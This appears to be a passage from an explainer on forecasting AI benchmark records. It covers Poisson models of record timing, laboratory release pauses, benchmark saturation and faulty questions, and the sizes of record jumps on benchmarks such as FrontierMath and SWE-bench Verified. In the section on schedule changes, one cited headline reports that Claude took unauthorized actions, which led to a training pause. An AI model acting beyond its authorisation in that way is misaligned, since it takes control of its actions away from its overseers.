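If rivals release models together, the same number of launches falls into fewer groups, and the record is more likely to stay unchanged in a given month. Suppose there are 16 launches a year and q is 25%. If the launches are spread out at random, the chance of no change in a month is 72%. If they always come in pairs, and the two models in a pair succeed or fail independently, the chance is 75%. If the two models in a pair always either both beat the record or both fail, it is 85%. Pairing therefore matters mainly when the rivals' scores are also closely linked,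 for example because both have just adopted the same new method.

When a laboratory has announced a launch date, the forecaster should take that model out of the Poisson process and give it its own probability. If the model has an 80% chance of arriving before the closing date and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of beating the record, there is a 60% chance that it leaves the record unchanged. If the month's other launches leave a 72% chance of no change, including the announced model lowers that chance to 0.6 × 0.72, or about 43%.

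### When a laboratory changes its schedule

Laboratories decide when to publish, so a publication rate can change overnight. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that this meant "pushing back some model launches".

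Amodei announced a separate delay in the same essay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next generation of models from November to January. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company may extend this delay and will try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next.

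Forecasters should consider these measures separately. The release pause can lower the record rate immediately. The pretraining delay affects models that would have come out later, so it matters little for a question that closes in December. The 14-day wait restricts research inside the company and doesn't directly delay the publication of scores. Press coverage made the distinction easy to miss because Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a public release, while Constantin and Nolan describe a delay to training.

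The effect of the pause depends on how much of the total rate comes from Anthropic. Anthropic made eight of the 16 launches counted above. If a quarter of all launches beat the record, the two companies together set four records a year. Without Anthropic, the rate is two a year, and the chance of no change rises from 72% to 85% over one month and from 37% to 61% over three.

That calculation assumes that pausing a model's release also keeps its score unpublished. Steinhardt's MATH question allowed unreleased models if the laboratory reported the result in a paper or through an official channel. Under such rules, Anthropic could set a record during the pause, as Mythos Preview's scores appeared without a general release. It could also keep both a strong model and its scores private. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic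 was using a model called Model 2 heavily inside the company in August 2026 and had no plans to release it.

Several laboratories may also slow down for the same reason. The August report notes that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as slowing or pausing some training and releases, though neither was stopping. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that Congress set speed limits on AI development, which would lower the rates of all American laboratories at once. A forecaster who thinks a shared slowdown is possible should calculate the chance of no change with and without it and average the two, as with any other uncertainty about the rate.

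Competition partly offsets the effect of the pause. Constantin quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If that is right, a rival will often reach the score Anthropic would have published, but somewhat later. The pause then has a large effect on a one-month forecast and a much smaller one on a one-year forecast.

If the rate changes during the horizon, the forecaster can multiply each rate by the time it applies, add the results and put the total in the exponent. Suppose the pause lasts for the first two months of a three-month horizon, and Anthropic then returns to its usual schedule. The total is 2 × 2/12 + 4 × 1/12 = 0.67, which gives a 51% chance of no change. But if Anthropic also releases the postponed models in the third month, the total rises to 1 and the chance falls to 37%, the same as without a pause.

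## Does a long flat stretch mean that progress has stopped?

A record may have stood for a year because nobody published a score, or because laboratories tested new models that fell short of it. The best scores may be close to the *ceiling*, the highest score that the benchmark's questions and grading allow. Researchers may also have switched to other benchmarks. A forecaster needs data beyond the record to tell these cases apart.

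| Why the record is flat | What a forecaster would see | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has published | Few relevant models or papers of any kind | The next strong model may well set a record |
| Attempts fell short | New scores scattered below the record | A record once models improve enough, sooner if the failed scores are rising |
| The benchmark is near its ceiling | New scores bunched just below the record, with models failing the same questions | Small gains or none |
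| Researchers moved on | New models that come without a score on this benchmark | No change, even if a new model could easily beat the record |

### What a long wait shows

If records fall at a known, constant rate, the length of the wait carries no information. Under the Poisson model, with a record rate of λ a year, the chance of no record in the next h years after w years without one is

exp(−λ(w + h)) / exp(−λw) = exp(−λh).

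The wait w cancels out, so at 1.7 records a year, the chance of another year without a record is 18%, whether the last one was set yesterday or three years ago.

In practice forecasters have to estimate the rate, and a year without a record lowers the estimate. Suppose a benchmark had six records in 3.5 years, or 1.7 a year. After one more year with none, the estimate is six records in 4.5 years, or 1.3 a year. Under the earlier formula for an uncertain rate, the chance of no record in the next year rises from 22% before that year to 30% after it.

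That calculation still assumes that records will keep falling at some rate. A forecaster may also suspect that the benchmark is exhausted, meaning that no attempt will ever beat the record. Suppose the forecaster gives this a 20% chance at the start. An exhausted benchmark is certain to have an empty year, while an active one with 1.7 records a year has an 18% chance of one. By Bayes' rule,

P(exhausted, given an empty year) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.18) = 58%.

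The same calculation gives 37% after half a year and 88% after two years. The result depends heavily on the starting belief. A forecaster who began at 5% would be at only 22% after a year without a new record.

The effect of a year without a new record depends on the forecast's horizon. It raises the chance of no new record over the following year from 35% to 66%. Over the following month, the chance rises only from 89% to 94%, because the record would probably have stood that long anyway.

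A long wait can also mean that a record is due. If a laboratory launches models on a fairly regular schedule, as Anthropic did before its November pause, the next launch becomes more likely as time passes.

### Counting the failed attempts

The number of failed attempts is a better guide to whether a benchmark is exhausted than the time since its last record, because a year without a new record is no evidence of exhaustion if nobody tried the benchmark that year. Suppose that each attempt on an active benchmark has a 25% chance of beating the record, and that the forecaster again starts by assuming a 20% chance that the benchmark is exhausted.

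| Failed attempts in a row | Chance that the benchmark is exhausted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Only serious attempts at the record count. A small, cheap model would probably have missed it whether or not progress had stopped, and ten versions of one model are closer to one attempt than to ten.

The scores of attempts that fell short of the record also help show whether progress has stopped. If the best new scores over a year were 60%, 64% and 67% against a record of 70%, the record probably won't last long. If models from five laboratories all scored between 69% and 70%, they may have reached the benchmark's ceiling, or they may share a weakness that the next generation will not have. Finding out requires checking which questions they fail.

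In October 2025, the best single run on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the AI research group Epoch AI, had solved 29% of the problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that over 32 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, though each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Across every run of every model that Epoch had on file, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. The models could already solve many problems that they did not solve reliably, so the record had plenty of room to rise.

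Epoch guessed that the models of the time would solve less than 70% of the problems, even with unlimited runs. It allowed another 10% for faulty problems, which left 20% that were probably too hard for those models. The allowance for faults was much too small. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version released that June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). If we replace the 10% with a third, nothing remains of the 20%. Some of the problems that seemed too hard may have had wrong answers on file.

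### Flat records before 2021

The largest survey of flat stretches uses data that end in mid-2021, before the current generation of AI models. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues gathered results on 3,765 language and computer-vision benchmarks from the website Papers With Code. Only about half had results from three or more dates. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the record curves by shape, including only those with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks have several performance measures.

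| Pattern | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Stagnation or saturation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

Of the 619 curves in the two stagnating groups, 39% had a late burst. This suggests that a flat record often moves again, but 39% is not a reliable probability for forecasting. Some of the other 378 curves may have jumped after the data ended, and nobody could have known in advance which group a flat curve would join. The requirement of five entries also removed many benchmarks that researchers had abandoned early. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress was hard to predict and prone to sudden bursts.

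Some of the flat stretches may not have been real. To check how complete the website was, Ott and colleagues read 365 papers that cited 20 of the benchmarks, and found that 14 reported a record. At that rate, about 291 papers in the whole literature on these benchmarks would contain records, but the website had only 95, about a third. Because the estimate is based on just 14 papers, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Missing records make a curve look flat for longer and make the next jump look bigger.

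### Measuring saturation in 2026

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* covers 60 text benchmarks, chosen mainly from developers' reports published between January 2022 and November 2025 and from widely cited papers. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only *stagnated*, and the scores may separate again as models improve.

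The study's saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. For a benchmark with n questions,

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n],

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

S = exp(−R²).

SE is an estimate of how far apart two scores could be by chance. S is close to 1 when the five best models have nearly equal scores and close to 0 when their scores are far apart.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an S of at least 0.7. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, although the rise in the index with age was not statistically significant on its own. In a regression on many properties, older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less so. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because a larger n makes SE smaller. Keeping the questions secret made no clear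 difference, but only four benchmarks did so.

A high index is weak evidence that a record will stay where it is. The study uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, it also uses √n where the usual formula for a standard error has n. On a 2,500-question exam where the five best models score between 55% and 60%, S is 0.77, which counts as high saturation even though the record is 40 points below the maximum. With n instead of √n, S would be almost zero. When the researchers made this change, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% remained in the same saturation category.

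According to the study, stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart because good estimates of noise and ceilings are rare. The study leaves the task of separating real saturation from temporary plateaus to future work that follows leaderboards continuously.

### Why the ceiling is below 100%

Most benchmarks contain some faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong on a share e of them, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − e. Sometimes the grader accepts a model's answer to a faulty question anyway, for instance because the model has guessed what the question's author had in mind. If that happens on a share m of the faulty questions, a model that gets every sound question right scores

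1 − e + em.

If 10% of the questions are faulty and m = 0, the ceiling is 90%. A record of 88% can then rise by at most two points instead of twelve.

When scores are near the top of the scale, faulty questions can account for most of the remaining errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that this was true of most of the older benchmarks it examined. On one of them, cleaning up the questions cut the average number of errors per model from 56.2 to 9.9. But almost every model still made some mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark, so models still had room to improve.

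Faulty labels also contributed to a plateau in word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best published scores stayed between 79% and 83% for years while researchers tried to raise them with better models. A human expert scored 91% on a sample from a partly corrected version of the test, which showed that higher scores were possible. Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers review the most doubtful items in that version. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, and the best model now scores 95.6%.

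Better models explain much of that rise. Philippov and colleagues' own small model scored 87.4% before the new corrections and 90.5% after them, so the corrections raised its score by about three points. This estimate may be too high, because the same AI model was used in making both the small model's training labels and the corrections. Bad labels had also held systems back during training. When the team relabelled the training data and retrained three older systems without changing their design, the scores rose by several points on tests that had not been relabelled.

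### The plateau on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real software problem, and hidden tests check the fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required details or features the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

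*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) converts this to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If those tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the record had little room left to rise.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Mythos Preview, 13 points above the February record. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos system card preview* had thought the benchmark clearly saturated well below 100% and had not been sure such a score was possible.

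At 93.9%, the model failed only about 30 tasks. Even if all of them were faulty, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks, so m was above 60%. It may have remembered some solutions, since the tasks come from public code that models may have seen in training. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the original fixes.

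Anthropic checked whether memorized fixes explained the jump by removing tasks on which any of the tested models seemed to have copied the original fix. At the check's main setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks on each of three related benchmarks, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The check could miss a fix that a model remembered but wrote differently, but the lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of it.

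Later work suggests that faulty tests make tasks harder but not impossible. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models judge whether each task's tests required unstated details. Both flagged 23% of the tasks. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. When they had an AI model loosen the tests, 61% of 2,186 failed solutions to flagged tasks passed. But when they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks also passed, so some of the 61% may have been wrong.

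Some faults raise scores instead. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a harder replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Subtracting them would give a ceiling of 70%, but the record had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. A forecaster therefore has to know what kind of faults a benchmark has before using the number of faults to estimate a ceiling.

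SWE-bench Verified also shows how developers can stop using a benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic's comparison that April included no SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A forecaster who kept counting OpenAI's launches as attempts at the record would have overestimated the rate of new records. If the other laboratories also stop reporting scores, the record could stay level for years while coding models keep improving.

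## How large are the jumps?

A forecaster also has to estimate how much each new record will improve on the last. Three or four past jumps on the same benchmark provide little evidence, so most of the information has to come from other benchmarks. The fullest study of jump sizes is Erdil and Sevilla's, which covers benchmark results up to November 2021. They found that jumps tend to shrink as records accumulate, but vary widely in size around this trend.

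### Learning from speedruns

Erdil and Sevilla began with speedrunning because patterns are hard to find in benchmark data. Benchmarks use many different measures, and each benchmark has only a few records. Speedruns are all measured by the time taken to finish a game, and speedrun.com keeps long, dated series of records. The 25 categories they used (a category is a game with a particular set of rules) came from the 100 most popular games on the site and contained 1,731 records by October 2022. A larger set of 53 categories gave much the same results.

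When they plotted the average improvement against the number of earlier records, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a *power law*, which means that the improvement is proportional to a fixed power of the record's number. They wrote this as

log( log( R(c,t) / R(c,t+1) ) ) = α(c) + β(c) × log t + ε(c,t).

- R(c,t) is the time of record number t in category c.
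- α(c) sets the size of the first improvement in that category.
- β(c) sets how quickly later improvements shrink. If β is −1, the tenth is typically a tenth the size of the first.
- ε(c,t) is random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same spread everywhere.

The inner logarithm measures the proportional improvement, so a record that is 2% faster gives about 0.02. The outer logarithm turns the power law into a straight line.

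This is a *random-effects* model, in which each category has its own α and β, assumed to be drawn from normal distributions that all the categories share. The estimate for a category falls between what its own records suggest and the average across categories, and is closer to the average when the category has few records. Based on the first ten records in each category, the average α was −2.03 and the average β was −1.30, so a typical first improvement cut the record by about 12%, the fifth by 1.6% and the ninth by 0.8%.

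To see how much pooling helped, Erdil and Sevilla compared the pooled model with separate fits for each category. They measured mean L² error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Fitted to only three records per category, the pooled model had an error of 3.29% on later improvements, compared with 3.54% for the separate fits and 3.55% for always predicting zero. The separate fits did worse even though they could use every record up to the one they were forecasting. At 20 records per category the two methods had equal error, and at 30 the separate fits had slightly less. Benchmarks almost never have 20 records, so pooling should help with forecasting them.

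### The same model for benchmarks

For benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla took their 1,552 improvements from Papers With Code. They converted every score to an error rate R between 0 and 1 and measured each jump in log-odds:

log( L(R(c,t)) − L(R(c,t+1)) ) = α(c) + β(c) × log t + ε(c,t), where L stands for the log-odds.

The log-odds of the error rate fall by exactly as much as the log-odds of the score rise, so the difference on the left is the jump in the record.

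They fitted the model to the 254 benchmarks with at least four record results, leaving out the last improvement on each as a test. That left 967 improvements, or 3.8 per benchmark. The average α was −1.545 and β was −0.573. Letting β differ between benchmarks did not improve the forecasts, so they gave all of them the same value. On an average benchmark, the median size of jump number t is then

0.213 × t^(−0.573).

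This gives 0.21 for the first jump, 0.085 for the fifth and 0.057 for the tenth. Starting from a score of 50%, those are rises of 5.3, 2.1 and 1.4 percentage points.

The fitted variances also determine how much weight to give a benchmark's own history. The random error has a variance of 1.16, while the variance of α between benchmarks is only 0.20. After n jumps, the benchmark's own average therefore gets a weight of about n/(n + 5.7), and the average of all benchmarks gets the rest. The benchmark's own weight is 34% after three jumps and reaches 50% after about six.

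The value of β also affects where the record ends up. If β is below −1, the jumps shrink so fast that their sum stays finite, and the record approaches a limit short of perfection. If β is −1 or higher, the sum grows without limit. A fit to 50 speedrun records per category gave a β of −0.93, close to the boundary. The values for benchmarks were well above −1, which Erdil and Sevilla took as a sign that benchmarks were far from saturated. They did not expect this to last, since most benchmarks probably have some errors that no model can remove.

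That conclusion about saturation depends on the power law. Erdil and Sevilla also tried exponential decay, in which each jump is typically a fixed fraction of the one before, so the jumps have a finite sum however slowly they shrink. The two versions forecast almost equally well, with L² errors of 16.9% for the power law and 17.3% for exponential decay, and the data could not show which was right. Their summary, Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, therefore presents the finding as conditional on a power law. With four or five records per benchmark, a slowdown near the ceiling would be hard to see anyway.

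For the next jump or two, the choice between the two curves matters little, because the random error is much larger than the difference between them.

### How much jump sizes vary

The random error had a standard deviation of about 1 for both speedruns and benchmarks. Because the model uses the logarithm of the jump, an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the jump by e, or about 2.7. A 95% range extends about two standard deviations either side of the median, so its top is about 55 (e⁴) times its bottom.

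The table shows the spread for the fifth jump on an average benchmark, using the fitted standard deviation of 1.08.

| Percentile of jump size | Jump in log-odds | New record if the old one was 50% | New record if the old one was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.014 | 50.4% | 90.1% |
| 25th | 0.041 | 51.0% | 90.4% |
| 50th | 0.085 | 52.1% | 90.7% |
| 75th | 0.18 | 54.4% | 91.5% |
| 95th | 0.50 | 62.2% | 93.7% |

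The distribution of jump sizes is very lopsided. The median jump is 0.085, but a few large jumps raise the mean to 0.15. A forecaster who multiplies the expected number of records by the median jump will underestimate the average rise by almost half.

About 2% of the model's forecasts were off by a factor of e², or 7.4, which is roughly the share expected under a normal distribution. From this, Erdil and Sevilla estimate that very large jumps occur about once in 50 improvements. They describe these jumps as "an order of magnitude" above the recent past, which slightly overstates a factor of 7.4. With a standard deviation of 1, a jump of ten times the median should occur about once in 94 improvements.

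Large surprises are more common on a new benchmark because the forecaster does not yet know its α. Adding the two variances gives a standard deviation of 1.17, so a jump has about a one in 23 chance of being more than 7.4 times the expected median.

The model also assumes that random errors are independent of each other. In some speedruns, however, progress was slow for a long time and then switched to a faster pace, perhaps for many records. Erdil and Sevilla call these switches trend breaks and found too few of them to model. More complicated models that allowed for hidden changes of pace did no better than the simple regression.

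### What the tests show

On the 254 improvements left out of the fit, the power-law model clearly beat the forecast of zero improvement.

| Forecast | Mean L² error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero improvement | 24.0% | 16.9% |
| Exponential decay | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Power law | 16.9% | 10.6% |

These percentages make more sense as proportional changes and are probably not percentage points of accuracy. The average error of a zero forecast equals the average size of the jump, and the fitted model implies an average last jump of about 0.17 in log-odds, which is at most about four percentage points.

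The result is less impressive than it looks, because the test included only cases in which the record had risen. A forecast of zero was certain to be wrong, and any positive guess smaller than twice the true jump would have beaten it. If jump sizes follow the fitted model, always guessing the overall median would have produced about 24% less absolute error than the zero forecast. The actual model produced 37% less. So perhaps two-thirds of the gain came from knowing that a jump had happened, and the rest from knowing which benchmark it was and how many records had come before.

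A better test would use a baseline that also predicts positive jumps. For speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla tried a moving average of past improvements, choosing its settings with hindsight. The pooled model had a smaller error, 3.20% against 3.32%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Erdil and Sevilla did not run this comparison for benchmarks because the series were too short.

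Forecasters usually have to predict where the record will stand on a given date, and the benchmark test doesn't measure that either. Over a month in which the record doesn't change, the zero forecast is exactly right and the jump model, used alone, is wrong.

They did test forecasts for specific dates on speedruns. Starting at each record from the 15th to the 45th in a category, they simulated when later records would come and how large each improvement would be, then compared the result with the actual record eight weeks later. The error was 3.17%, against 3.99% for a forecast of no change, and the difference was highly significant. This is good evidence that combining a model of timing with a model of size can produce a better forecast than assuming no change.

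However, every forecast in this test started on the day of a record, and records come in clusters. Suppose a category has ten records in January and none for the next two years. Another record will follow within eight weeks for nine of the ten forecasts from those days, but for at most 8% of forecasts from random days in that first year. The test therefore contains too many busy periods, which makes the no-change forecast look worse than it would on an ordinary day. Forecasts that start a few days apart also share most of their eight weeks, so the evidence is probably weaker than the reported p-value of less than one in a million suggests.

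### FrontierMath and the o3 jump

The study's data end before the current generation of models, so its numbers need checking against newer records. The next table compares them with records on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The last column gives the median size the 2021 model would have predicted for each jump, based on the jump's number.

| Date | Model | Score | Jump in log-odds | Median in the 2021 model |
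|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six early models | 2% | | |
| December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI) | 24% | 2.74 | 0.21 |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | 29% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37.6% | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) | 40.3% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 50% | 0.39 | 0.08 |

The jump with o3 was 13 times the expected median. Under the model, the first jump on a benchmark with no history has about a one in 70 chance of being at least that large. The o3 jump also exceeds 2.2, the model's average total for 13 improvements, which is the number in the longest series in the 2021 data.

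Several things made the jump look bigger than it was. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%, according to its review of a survey of 2025 forecasts. With that score, the jump would be 2.42. The questions had also changed. Early models took a version with 119 problems and o3 took one with 180, according to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*. Log-odds are also very sensitive to small differences in scores near zero. The starting score was described only as below 2%, which on 119 problems means at most two correct answers. If it had been 1%, the jump to 24% would have been 3.44. Even so, the jump is unusually large under any reasonable correction.

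After such a result, the pooled model forecasts that the next record will be 28%. It gives one past jump a weight of only 15%, which raises the expected median for the second jump from 0.14 to 0.21. Assuming the same rise in log-odds again would have given a forecast of 83%. The next record in the table was 29%. In hindsight, Epoch AI's review describes reading too much into o3 as one of the mistakes behind its writer's expectation that FrontierMath would clearly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

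The table may be missing a smaller record before each of the later rows. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* presents 29% as the record at the time, but by November Aigazine was listing the older GPT-5 at 32.4%. If that score counts, Gemini 3 Pro's jump was 0.23 instead of 0.39.

Developers' announcements can also mislead about the size of a jump, because they usually compare a new model with the company's previous one. OpenAI compared GPT-5.2's 40.3% with GPT-5.1's 31.0%, a gain of 9.3 points, but the record rose by only 2.7 points because Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 37.6%. On Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, the same announcement reported 14.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 12.5% for its predecessor. The record there did not change, since Gemini 3 Pro had scored 18.8%.

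### Tier 4, from 10% to 100%

Tier 4 originally had 48 private problems, so each score is a small whole number of correct answers. Deep Think solved five. GPT-5 Pro then solved six, a lead that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* calls statistically insignificant. Gemini 3 Pro solved nine in November 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in January 2026, a jump that Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* calls substantial. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, or 18 problems, in March. In log-odds, the four jumps were 0.21, 0.48, 0.68 and 0.28.

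All four jumps are above the old medians, but the test is so short that they could hardly have been below them. Going from five correct answers to six is a jump of 0.21. The small jumps that make up half of the old distribution cannot occur on this benchmark until scores are much closer to the middle of the range.

In June 2026 Epoch corrected the problems and started a new series, with 41 private problems in Tier 4. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for that model, or 40 of the 41 problems. The best earlier score in the same comparison was 87.8%, or 36 problems, so the increase was 1.71 in log-odds. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* shows in its comparison of models that the best score has since reached 100%. Solving the last problem was an infinite jump in log-odds, which have no finite value at 100%.

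A common fix is to add half a correct answer and half a wrong one to every count. The jump from 36 to 40 problems is then 1.40, and the one from 40 to 41 is 1.12. These values are finite, but they depend on the arbitrary choice of one half. Within a few questions of either end of the scale, a forecaster does better to count questions, for instance by giving a probability to each possible number left unsolved.

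### Two more benchmarks

ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a longer run of records. The scores up to April 2026 come from There's An AI For That, a site that collects them. The later ones come from OpenAI's September comparison and are listed by each model's release month.

| Date | Model | Record | Rise in points | Jump in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | | |
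| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | 16.6 | 0.67 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | 15.0 | 0.64 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 7.9 | 0.40 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | 6.2 | 0.39 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 4.2 | 0.38 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 3.3 | 0.40 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 2.5 | 0.43 |

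Progress seems to fade when measured in percentage points, but in log-odds the last three jumps are about as large as those of 19 February and 5 March. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of the eight jumps gives a β of −0.37 with a standard error of 0.25, which is compatible with both the earlier value of −0.57 and no shrinking.

The sequence is not completely reliable. The site keeps one score per model and dates the 45.1% score of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think to 12 February 2026. But *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, which covers the December launch of GPT-5.2, mentions a preview of Deep Think on the ARC leaderboards. If the 45.1% belongs to that preview, the December jump splits into two of about 0.31 and 0.36. The list would then also be missing a higher score for the February version, which could change the later jumps.

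On Humanity's Last Exam, the early jumps were large. Within weeks of the benchmark's release, OpenAI's deep research scored 26%, compared with 8% for o1 (McKenna, 2025). That is a jump of 1.40 in log-odds, although deep research could search the web and o1 could not.

Consecutive jumps can be uneven, as the latest records on the exam show. The tool-assisted record rose from 64.7% in April 2026 to 74.2% in November. Between them, Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, scored 65.0% according to OpenAI's comparison. The rise of 0.45 in log-odds therefore consisted of a jump of 0.013 followed by one of 0.44, more than 30 times as large.

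Test conditions can affect the size of a jump even more than the model does. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer interactive benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up (Buntz, 2026) and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. Measured from Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, the jump is 1.36 with the standard set-up and 7.74 with OpenAI's.

### Does the old pattern still hold?

Jump sizes still vary widely. For the 17 jumps above on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, the original Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2, the logarithm of the jump has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Adding the last two jumps on Humanity's Last Exam raises it to 1.0, almost the old value. Most of that increase comes from a single tiny jump, so the estimate depends on how carefully small jumps are recorded.

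The median of the 17 jumps is 0.39, about four times what the 2021 model predicts for a third or fourth jump. Missing records explain part of the difference, since two small jumps look like one large one when the record between them is not listed. But the old data was incomplete too, because it came from Papers With Code, which held only about a third of the records in the literature that Ott and colleagues checked.

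Total gains are better evidence because they do not depend on how many steps are missing. Epoch AI's review gives scores for several benchmarks from around the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Start | After o3 | End of 2025 | Total gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40.7% | 3.5 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | | 82% | 2.1 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | | 72.6% | 2.1 |
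| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 80.9% | 1.2 |

Cybench and OSWorld each gained about as much in a year as 13 records would add under the old model. OSWorld's figure is less reliable because its maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The survey's organisers also chose benchmarks on which they thought progress would matter, so scores on these may have risen faster than on most. Still, gains this large on four different benchmarks are hard to attribute to record-keeping and suggest that jumps have become larger.

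The table also shows how much of a year's progress can come from one AI model. The o3 jump accounts for 78% of the gain on FrontierMath and 59% of the gain on SWE-bench Verified. Large jumps on two benchmarks from the same AI model are more like a trend break than two independent lucky results, and the 2021 model cannot represent that.

For a benchmark on which the leading laboratories are still trying to improve, a sensible forecast keeps the log-odds scale and the wide spread but uses a larger typical jump. The record on Humanity's Last Exam is 74.2%. The old model's median for a tenth jump would put the next record at 75.3%, while the recent median jump of 0.39 in log-odds would put it at 80.9%. Lists of notable results tend to leave out small records, so the best single guess is probably between the two.

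## What does the whole forecast look like?

A complete forecast combines the chance that a new record is set before the closing date with the likely size of the jumps. The probability that the record stays at today's value, m, is a point mass, p₀. The remaining probability, 1 − p₀, is spread over higher scores. Statisticians call this a *mixed distribution* because it combines a point mass with a continuous range of values.

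Take a benchmark with a record of 60%, on which 1.7 new records fall a year, each worth exactly 0.3 in log-odds. The rate counts only results that beat the record, so failed attempts no longer matter. In log-odds, 60% is 0.405. One jump raises it to 0.705, or 66.9%, and two jumps raise it to 1.005, or 73.2%. If the records form a Poisson process, the chances are:

| New records | Score on the closing date | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
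|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 87% | 65% | 18% |
| One | 66.9% | 12% | 28% | 31% |
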